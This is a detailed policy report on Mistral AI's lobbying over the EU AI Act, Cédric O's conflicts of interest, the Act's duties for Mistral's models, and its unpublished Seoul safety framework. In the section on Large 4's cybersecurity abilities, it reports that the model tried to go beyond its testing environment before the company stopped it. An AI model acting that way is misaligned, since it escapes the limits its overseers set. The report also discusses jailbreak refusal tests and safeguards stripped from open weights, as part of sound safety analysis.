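The Senate exchange took place on 20 December 2023, after the French press reported how much O stood to gain from Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a reported figure of €23 million, which was probably the value of his shares after the December funding round, not money he had received.

Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, accused O of influencing France's position in order to weaken the Act (Sénat, 2023). She asked how a former minister working for a private company could sit on a committee that advised the government on AI. Barrot replied that private interests had not dictated France's position and that the government had listened to everyone concerned. He left the question about O to the HATVP, the French authority that checks former ministers' new jobs for conflicts of interest. Morin-Desailly responded that O had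 never declared his work for Mistral to the authority.

The restrictions on O date from HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), which allowed him to set up a consultancy after leaving office. Until 20 May 2025, he could not approach the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs for lobbying or any other business purpose. He also could not approach serving ministers who had been in government with him, or former ministerial staff who still held public posts, for three years after they had last worked together.

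The ruling barred him from working for or investing in companies that he had supervised, signed contracts with or advised on as a minister. For other digital companies, it only suggested that he consult the authority first. This is narrower than Corporate Europe Observatory's account, which says the authority also forbade him to own shares in technology companies. Because of the rule about past dealings, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) stopped him from joining the board of the technology company Atos, whose state subsidies his office had advised on. The rule could hardly apply to Mistral, which was founded almost a year after he left office.

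Morin-Desailly's complaint about the missing declaration is harder to assess. The 2022 ruling required O to return to HATVP before starting any new professional activity within three years. He held his Mistral shares through Nopeunteo, a company he founded in July 2022, which appears to be the consultancy that HATVP had approved. He could argue that Mistral was a client of that business and not a new activity. That argument is not very convincing for a company he says he co-founded, but the ruling does not define what counts as a new activity.

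Whether O broke the lobbying ban depends on whom he spoke to. The ban covered Bruno Le Maire, who was still economy minister, and Borne, who had been a minister alongside O. As I read the ruling, it did not cover the EU institutions or Macron, because the French president is not formally a member of the government. Neither Morin-Desailly nor Corporate Europe Observatory identifies a meeting that would have broken the ban. O's seat on Borne's committee let him legitimately advise the government on AI while Mistral was paying him to represent it. That is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, whether or not it broke a rule.

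In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). No outcome appears to be public. The authority approved three of his other projects, with similar limits on lobbying. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) concerns the board of the consultancy Artefact, *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) the board of the digital services company Solocal, and *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) his own education business. None of these rulings mentions Mistral.

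Critics also accuse O of changing his views when he changed jobs. In 2022, as a minister, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that made Europe's rules differ from America's. He told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that his positions had not changed "one iota" (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). In his account, the original Act was balanced because it regulated uses, and he objected only when legislators began to regulate the technology itself.

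His record partly supports this. The 2022 remark came before ChatGPT and did not mention foundation models. At the inquiry he also regretted the postponement of rules for high-risk AI, although those rules would affect his own business, which makes educational products for children. But he said the provisions he opposed had appeared in September 2023, although Parliament had adopted its rules for foundation models that June and the open letter he helped initiate had attacked them the same month. Consistency would not settle the conflict of interest either, since a lobbyist can sincerely believe in a position that also makes him money.

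### The Microsoft partnership

On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the ambassadors' vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers, and Mistral would use Microsoft's computers for training. The investment was only about 3% of what Mistral had raised by the end of 2023, but it gave an American technology company a stake in a firm that France had defended as a European alternative to such companies.

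MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the Act. The overlap does not establish that Microsoft directed the lobbying or that Mistral changed its demands to please Microsoft. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal had already been in preparation during the negotiations on the Act. He said many people involved in the Act had noticed that large American companies lobbied less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

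Green MEPs asked commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency and conflicts of interest. The Commission said it would look into the partnership under competition law, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A competition review would not settle whether legislators should have known about the deal. Corporate Europe Observatory reports no reply from Mistral to the accusation.

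Some evidence suggests that Mistral was not a front for Microsoft, because the two companies asked for different things. In a paper of 13 October 2023, Microsoft asked governments to limit the rules to the most capable models. Mensch rejected dividing models into such tiers the following month. Mistral could still have been useful to Microsoft, because a French startup could argue for European independence in a way that an American company could not.

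The more serious question may be whether Mistral told French officials about the talks. No published account of the controversy settles this. If it did, they defended it as a European champion with full knowledge of its plans. If it did not, they lacked information that might have changed how they weighed its arguments.

### Did Mistral tip the scales?

Corporate Europe Observatory claims that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" after a long campaign by the large American companies. The case for this rests on Mistral and Aleph Alpha's access to ministers, the timing of the governments' opposition, and the similarity between the two companies' arguments and the governments' non-paper. Taylor Wessing also wrote at the time that France, Germany and Italy had acted under pressure from domestic AI companies.

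The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems because the argument predates Mistral. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023, a month before Mistral's founding, that the rules should target risky uses of AI rather than AI itself. OpenAI had taken a similar line shortly before it released ChatGPT. A French official who held this view in November could have taken it from Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI or the Commission's original proposal, which also regulated uses.

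American companies had also lobbied on a much larger scale. *Byte by byte* counts 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and twelve with civil society. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff. Meta sent governments a 134-page document imitating the negotiators' working table, with its own suggested wording in the final column. In August the US government also proposed edits, including one that would have let "sufficiently" independent experts check foundation models.

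The French and German governments also had reasons of their own to protect AI developers. In April 2023, an internal memo from Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the media attention. France's public investment bank invested in both of Mistral's 2023 funding rounds, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI's Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*, so the state had a financial as well as a political interest in the company. Barrot told the Senate that France had fallen behind the American technology giants and needed to get ahead of them in AI.

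These explanations are hard to separate from Mistral's influence. A government that wants a national AI industry will listen to the country's most promising AI company, and Mistral's success made the policy look realistic. I think Mistral probably strengthened France's opposition, through what it said and by giving France a specific company to defend. I am much less sure that France would have accepted the October compromise without Mistral.

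The evidence is better for Germany. The campaign group LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only applications of AI models, a point the German government later took up. Even these papers cannot show whether the government needed persuading. For Mistral, Corporate Europe Observatory cites meetings, a dinner and Cédric O's connections, but no comparable papers. Without records of what Mistral told French ministers and what they thought beforehand, nobody outside the government can say how much the company changed their minds.

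## What does the adopted AI Act require of Mistral?

For every general-purpose AI model it offers in the EU, Mistral must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and for most models it must also write documentation. If a model has systemic risk, Mistral must test it for severe dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Neither Mistral nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether any Mistral model has systemic risk. Based on what is known about its training, Mistral's largest model, Mistral Large 4, is close to the systemic-risk threshold, and more likely above it than below.

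### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Commission treats a model as a GPAI model if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. This is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk, and Mistral's large models almost certainly exceed it. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for the developer of such a model:

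- Write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, keep this up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the works whose owners have refused to let others mine them for data.
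- Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

These requirements do not oblige Mistral to make a model safer. If its evaluations found that a model discriminated against some job applicants, Mistral would have to document the result but would not have to correct the model.

Mensch's objection that transparency rules could expose trade secrets applies most to the training summary, which competitors can read. The summary is also sensitive because authors and publishers who suspect that Mistral used their work can read it. Authorities must keep the technical documentation confidential, and Mistral can protect trade secrets in what it tells the companies that use its models.

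According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the Union before they put a model on the market. Mistral is a French company, so it does not need one.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53 waives the first two duties, the documentation for authorities and the information for companies, when a developer releases a model under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

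The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The Act's recitals, which give the reasons for its provisions, note that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the developer complied with copyright law. For example, the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* page found the model's weights available for download but no information about the data used in pretraining, the main phase of training.

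Whether Mistral can use the exemption depends on each model's licence. Large 3, released in December 2025 under an Apache 2.0 licence, meets this condition. Large 4 probably does not, because its licence restricts reselling access, a commercially important use, while Article 53 requires a licence that allows use and distribution. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes the licence as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Medium 3.5, a smaller model, also has a modified MIT licence, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, so whether it qualifies depends on what the modification restricts. Models that Mistral sells without releasing the weights do not qualify.

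The exemption disadvantages small companies that build on open models. Suppose the ten-person company with the biased recruitment software had used Large 3 instead of Mistral 7B. If Large 3 is below the systemic-risk threshold, the company can read a summary of the training data, but Mistral has no duty to tell it about the model's limitations. If the company used a closed Mistral model, Mistral would have to give it that information. If Mistral withheld it, the company could complain to the European Commission through the procedure in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Open weights let the company examine Large 3 directly, but it may not have the staff.

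The AI Act's open-source exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. According to the recitals, openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse such models from the rules. This seems justified, since outsiders can examine a model only after its release, when it is too late to withdraw the weights.

### Additional duties for models with systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, public health or security, or society as a whole, and could spread widely through products built on those models. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* gives examples such as loss of human control over AI, help with chemical or biological attacks, and cyberattacks.

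For models in this tier, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds four duties to those in Article 53. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
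- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack.

Some of these requirements are harder to meet for a company that publishes its weights. Protecting the weights from theft matters only until release, and Mistral may never learn of an incident involving a model on someone else's computer. Article 55 does not forbid open release, but Mistral would have to consider these problems before publishing.

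### How close are Mistral's models to 10^25 FLOP?

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

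A standard formula gives a rough estimate of the computing that went into a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each training token, the model's prediction takes about two calculations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how the parameters should change takes about four more.

Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. At 6 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 738 billion FLOP, so the model would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 13.6 trillion tokens.

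Large 3 and Large 4 use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Large 4 contains 128 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and each token passes through four of them, plus one more that all tokens share. It has more than eight times as many parameters as Large 2 but needs less than half as much computing per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
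|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 123 billion | 13.6 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 40.7 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4, launch figure | about 1 trillion | 49 billion | 34.0 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4, later documentation | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 32.1 trillion |

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) gives the parameter counts for Large 3. For Large 4, The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* gives the launch figure, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives the later one. It is unclear whether the model changed between preview and release or Mistral counted the parameters differently.

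Mistral does not appear to have published the number of training tokens for any of these models, but other developers' figures suggest what is plausible. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which came out in the same week as Large 2, on more than 15 trillion tokens. If Mistral used a similar number, Large 2 passed the threshold. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. That many tokens would leave Large 3 slightly below the threshold but put Large 4 above it.

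Information about the chips allows a separate check. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* reports that Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips, each of which can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Developers get only part of this in practice. At 40% of the maximum, 3,000 chips would need about 96 days to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Without knowing how long Mistral trained the model, nobody can tell whether it passed the threshold.

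More is known about Large 4. The Straits Times reported that it was trained on 4,000 chips for two months, which would have been enough to reach 10^25 FLOP if each chip averaged about 4.8 × 10^14 operations per second. The Tribune gives the figure as 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, which would raise the required average to about 5.1 × 10^14. That is roughly a fifth of such a chip's maximum at the same precision, and large training runs often reach a higher share. At 35% of the maximum, the 4,000 chips would have performed about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

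This estimate could easily be too high. The two months may include time when the chips were idle or running tests, and models with many experts tend to use chips less efficiently. If all 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP had gone into a single pass over training text, Mistral would have needed about 58 trillion tokens, far more than Alibaba used for Qwen3. Some of the time probably went into reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. Chips often do fewer calculations per second during this phase. The total seems more likely to be a little above 10^25 than a little below, but there isn't enough published information to be sure.

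The Act counts cumulative training compute, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through further training. According to The Tribune, Mistral said at launch that Large 4 showed no sign of saturation and that the company expected "large and rapid improvements in the weeks and months to come". A new version built on the same model could therefore have systemic risk even if the first release did not.

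*High-impact / systemic risk (AI Regulation)*, a 2026 entry in a vendor's compliance glossary, names Mistral Large 2 among about 25 systemic-risk models worldwide. The claim is plausible given how much data other developers were using in 2024, but the entry is weak evidence for it because it gives no calculation for Large 2 and is not an official classification.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

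According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, developers must notify the Commission themselves within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers usually plan large training runs in detail, so Mistral could have to notify the Commission well before a model is finished.

In the notification, a developer can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the computing used, or that it has them but poses no systemic risk, as Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* explains. Under the Act, such arguments against the classification should succeed only "exceptionally". If the Commission finds them insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier.

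The first argument would be awkward but possible for Large 4, because Mistral advertises performance close to the most advanced models in several areas, though it compares the model mainly with other open ones. The second argument would be difficult because, according to news.at, Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real cyberattacks easier.

The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, including one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, which now has 60 independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computing used, and the kinds of input and output, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Large 4's trillion parameters would count under the first criterion, although most are inactive at any given time.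 A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

This power partly addresses the concern that a compute threshold would miss small but capable models. Quinn Emanuel notes that the Commission recognises compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. But the threshold applies automatically, while designation depends on officials or experts noticing a model and making a case.

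The threshold may also change, since the recital on Mishcon de Reya's website says it should move as algorithms and hardware improve. In late 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that "a handful of companies" made systemic-risk models. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP. It added that experts and EU governments wanted the threshold updated, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) noted that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year.

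A higher threshold could exempt Mistral from the presumption. If it were 10^26 FLOP, for example, Large 4 would need about 320 trillion training tokens to reach it. The Commission could still designate the model, but would have to justify doing so.

### Is any Mistral model officially in the upper tier?

Neither Mistral nor the Commission appears to have answered this publicly. After the release of Large 4's weights, news.at found no classification of the model in Mistral's documents. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets, but no official list naming a Mistral model appears to be public.

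The silence has several possible explanations. Mistral may have calculated that all its models are below the threshold. It may have notified the Commission privately, since the Act does not require either of them to publish a notification, or persuaded the Commission that a model poses no systemic risk. Mistral may also have failed to make a required notification, but there is no evidence of this. Its signature on the Code does not show which explanation is correct, because signing does not classify any particular model.

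The answer matters most for Large 4 because of its cybersecurity abilities. Mistral reports that in its own tests the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that the company had prevented it, according to CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*. Mistral planned to give security experts and government authorities a less restricted version before releasing the weights.

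If Large 4 is in the upper tier, the law requires Mistral to evaluate and reduce such risks, and the AI Office can check whether it has done enough. If the model is in the lower tier, Article 53 requires Mistral to document its tests but lets it decide how much to test and how much risk to accept. Customers and researchers cannot tell which tier the model is in, so they do not know whether Mistral's safety work on Large 4 is legally required or voluntary.

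### Dates, enforcement and fines

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. The later deadline applies to Large 2. Large 3 and Large 4 came out after the duties took effect and had to comply from release. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems did not change these dates.

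The Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described the change as making Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". The Commission, however, said its preferred tool would remain the "technical compliance dialogues" it had already been holding with developers, with formal powers for cases where these were not enough.

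If a developer doesn't sufficiently answer a formal request for information, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would work well against a model that Mistral runs on its own servers. With an open model, the Commission could make Mistral stop distributing the weights, but existing copies would remain in use.

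According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral's maximum fine would be €15 million if its turnover were €500 million or less, and €30 million if its turnover were €1 billion. Mistral has just raised €3 billion, so an order to withdraw a major model could be more damaging than the fine.

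The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the main duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must hear the developer first and take into account any commitments made under the Code, so Mistral's signature could affect the size of a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

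### "Perfectly manageable for us"

Mensch's remark to Le Monde about the final Act appears to date from early 2024, since Corporate Europe Observatory quoted it as recent just before Parliament's vote of 13 March. Mensch had opposed binding rules for models only four months earlier, so the remark is good evidence that Mistral did not expect the adopted version to cripple the company.

Mensch's comments to Le Monde are weaker evidence about the duties in Article 55. Mistral's open models at the time were small enough that their training used well under 10^25 FLOP, and they could benefit from the open-source exemption, so the Act mainly required a copyright policy and a training summary for them. Mistral Large, which the company launched in February without publishing the weights, also needed documentation. Large 4 may bring obligations that Mensch could still regard as distant when he spoke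 to the newspaper.

He has also described the regulation as "in a workable state", according to MLex's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*. He thought the Act might have been premature and too focused on technology, but he did not think regulation was Europe's biggest problem.

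## Has Mistral published the safety framework it promised in Seoul?

Mistral had not published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline it accepted in Seoul, and it does not appear to have published one since. It offers safety tools, tests its models and reports some of the results, but it has not said publicly which risks it would consider intolerable or what would make it withhold a model.

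### What Mistral promised

Under the Seoul commitments, Mistral and the other fifteen original signatories had until "the upcoming AI Summit in France" to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" (reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

Each company agreed to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training;
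- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them and give specific examples;
- describe the measures that would keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold.

Mistral promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no measure could keep the risk below a threshold. The signatories also agreed to assign responsibility for this work internally and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking it.

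Companies set their own thresholds, and their definitions of severe risk vary widely. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one of Anthropic's frameworks covers risks such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A usable framework also has to connect such harms to something the developer can measure, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without human help.

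The commitments let a company withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share those details with trusted bodies such as its own government. A company can also change its approach as the science develops, but should explain the change publicly. The promise to publish a framework still applies in both cases.

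The commitments also do not forbid open weights. Signatories agreed to strong security only for weights they have not released. But an open developer has fewer ways to keep a risk below its threshold, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

### The record since the Paris summit

The idea of such a framework comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea to 2023, and METR has since kept a public list of companies with a framework.

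In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral among seven organisations that had joined the commitments without publishing a framework. Some of the seven had joined after the Seoul summit. Of the original sixteen signatories, ten had published something by then, although xAI's document was only a draft. Two others had also released documents. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other four were Mistral, Inflection AI in the United States, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) in China.

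The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, had already reported on 19 February that ten of the sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled all components of the commitments. Its press release, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), names Mistral, Meta and xAI among the ten. Meta and xAI both had documents on METR's list, so the ten include companies with incomplete frameworks as well as companies with none. METR's list is therefore better evidence of whether Mistral had published a framework.

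By December 2025 Nvidia had published a framework. That month's copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* no longer lists Nvidia among the companies that haven't, but it still lists Mistral and the other five.

The AI Safety Index, which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists Mistral as having "No Public Safety Framework" and records that it signed the Seoul commitments but still had not published the framework. Readers could mistake the commitments themselves for a framework, because the index lists them under Mistral's name in the column where other companies' frameworks appear, with a note that they are there only for reference. A table that credits Mistral with a framework on this basis is wrong.

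The evidence since June is thinner. Mistral released Large 4 in October with much publicity about its safety tests, but the coverage does not mention a framework. The company could have posted one without announcing it, for example in its Trust Center, a web page where it keeps policies for customers. A framework that went unnoticed for months would do little for public accountability, but it would still mean that Mistral had eventually kept its promise.

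Publication alone would not show that Mistral manages severe risks well. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve published frameworks and found many of their commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%.

The documents still let outsiders check whether a company has weakened its commitments. The AI Safety Index criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. The reviewers could see this because the companies had published both the old and new pledges. Outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral has relaxed its own rules since 2024.

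### Last place in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the index in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Mistral came last with a score of 0.33, an F, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. DeepSeek (0.47) and xAI (0.65) also failed. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+.

Mistral received an F in five areas and a D- for sharing information. The overall score is the average of the six areas, and five zeros and a D- would average less than 0.2. So at least one reviewer must have graded Mistral above an F in one of those five areas.

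The missing framework directly explains part of the result. One of the six areas covers how companies' published frameworks identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk, and the evidence sheet has entries such as "Not applicable" for Mistral where the other companies' procedures appear. The missing framework also counts under information sharing, where one indicator concerns the Seoul commitments. Mistral got some credit in that area for signing the EU's Code, but the institute found no published system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), no detailed description of how the model should behave, and no information on whether Mistral reports serious incidents to governments.

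Mistral also failed the area on current harms, which depends more on how models perform than on what companies publish. The index reports that Mistral and DeepSeek did significantly worse than the other companies on safety benchmarks, which is harder to attribute to poor documentation. Mistral's result is for Large 3, however, and it has since released a much larger model.

To fill gaps in the public record, the institute emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions in April 2026. Five companies answered, but Mistral did not. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek as the others that did not respond. Mistral had no duty to answer a campaign group's questions, but by not responding it gave up a chance to describe work that it does not publish.

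The Future of Life Institute is not neutral, since it campaigns on AI risk and opposed Mistral in the 2023 dispute over foundation-model rules. It gathered the evidence and chose the reviewers, but the reviewers decided the grades. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company supports the institute's own call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. One area covers plans for surviving AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, so a company whose leaders think this danger is imaginary will probably do badly there.

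The method has other limits, several of which the institute acknowledges. It relies mainly on public information, so it cannot easily show whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential. The ranking covers only nine companies, and its selection rules guarantee Europe at least one place. It omits Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, which METR had also listed as having no frameworks. Mistral therefore ranks last among nine prominent developers, but not necessarily in the industry.

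For these reasons, the difference between 0.33 and 0.47 is a poor guide to whether Mistral is more dangerous than DeepSeek. The finding that Mistral has no public framework is much more reliable, because it does not depend on anyone's grading and METR had reached the same conclusion twice.

### What Mistral does publish about safety

Several of Mistral's safety measures fit Mensch's 2023 view that application makers should decide what a model may say, using tools from the model's developer. On 5 August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks the output of other models. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) explains that a developer writes a rule as a question in ordinary language, and Shieldstral answers yes or no with a safety score. A tutoring company, for example, could ask whether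 replies contain sexual content and block any that do. It can change the question without retraining Shieldstral.

Shieldstral helps customers enforce their own rules, but it does not commit Mistral to any rule about its models. Mistral's usage policy also addresses customers. According to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, the policy forbids them to use Mistral's products for illegal activity or to attack anyone's computer security. The company also has a Code of Conduct, but Mistral AI's *Do you have a Code of Conduct?* describes it as standards for its business operations and suppliers.

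Mistral's model cards are closer to what it promised. Separately from the framework, the signatories agreed to publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. A model card can do this, but it describes a finished model, while a framework has to state in advance which test results would be unacceptable.

The release of Large 4 is the best evidence that Mistral does some of this work in practice. Cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state institutions tested a less restricted version of the model before the release, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that Mistral planned to release the weights only after the security tests. This matches the Seoul promise to assess models before release and to have outsiders try to break them.

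It is unclear whether the testers examined the model that Mistral finally released. The published version had three more weeks of reinforcement learning than the preview, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). The release came only 23 days after the preview, so the training and the tests must have overlapped for much of that time. Mistral says the extra training improved the model's coding and defensive cybersecurity skills. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so the difference between the versions could matter.

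Mistral reports a 96.6% refusal rate for Large 4, averaged over three public tests (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm), and claims this is the highest rate for any open model. A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to help, but a threshold for severe risk usually concerns what the model could do if it did not decline. That ability matters more once the weights are public, because users can retrain the model to refuse less. Mistral warns that the protections on its own servers do not come with the downloaded weights, and that anyone running the model must add their own.

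| What Mistral promised in Seoul | What it has made public |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | None by 3 June 2026, and apparently none since |
| Assess models before release | It announced outside security tests of Large 4 and published some results of its own tests |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain them | No thresholds |
| Describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds | Moderation tools and refusal rates, with no thresholds to compare them with |
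| Say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold | No procedure |
| Report what models can and cannot do | Model cards and benchmark results |

Readers know that Mistral waited for the tests before releasing Large 4, but not what result would have stopped the release. Mistral may have decided that internally, but in Seoul it promised to make it public. If it had published a framework in 2025 that, for example, ruled out releasing the weights of any model that could break into a well-defended company network on its own, readers could have asked whether the testers had tried this with Large 4 and how close the model came. They could also have argued that the threshold was too high.

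### Could Mistral say that its models are not frontier AI?

The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this definition covers only a few models at any time. A developer behind the leaders could argue that it has no frontier model and therefore doesn't need to write a framework.

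Large 4's test results give this argument some support. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' general index, while at least five Chinese open models scored between 39 and 46. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that Mistral describes Large 4 as "closing the gap with frontier models" in areas such as coding and finance, a description that implies a gap remains.

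Its cybersecurity results are harder to interpret. In one test, a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, apparently because they refused the task. Large 4 scored lower than both of those models on the two other tests in the same cyber index. It may match the leading models in one potentially dangerous skill, but the Seoul definition does not specify whether one skill is enough.

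Even so, the definition is a weak excuse for publishing nothing. Tech Monitor's report on the commitments counted Mistral among the "smaller AI players" that joined, along with South Korea's Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute. If trailing the leaders excused a company, the promise would have meant little for these companies from the start. Naver published a framework anyway, as did Cohere and G42, two other signatories that were not among the leading developers.

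The purpose of a framework also counts against this reading. A developer is supposed to decide on its limits before a model reaches them, while it can still change its plans. If it waits until its model matches the best in the world, it has to set the limits when it has the most to gain from a release. A company that considers itself behind the frontier could start from METR's example, "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI".

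Mistral would also find it awkward to tell governments that its models are not frontier AI, because it tells customers that they are. On its website, the company says it was born "to put frontier AI in everyone’s hands". Marketing language does not settle how to read a definition, and many AI companies use "frontier" loosely because it is flattering. There is no public sign that Mistral has tried to make this argument to governments.

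### Mensch on extreme risk

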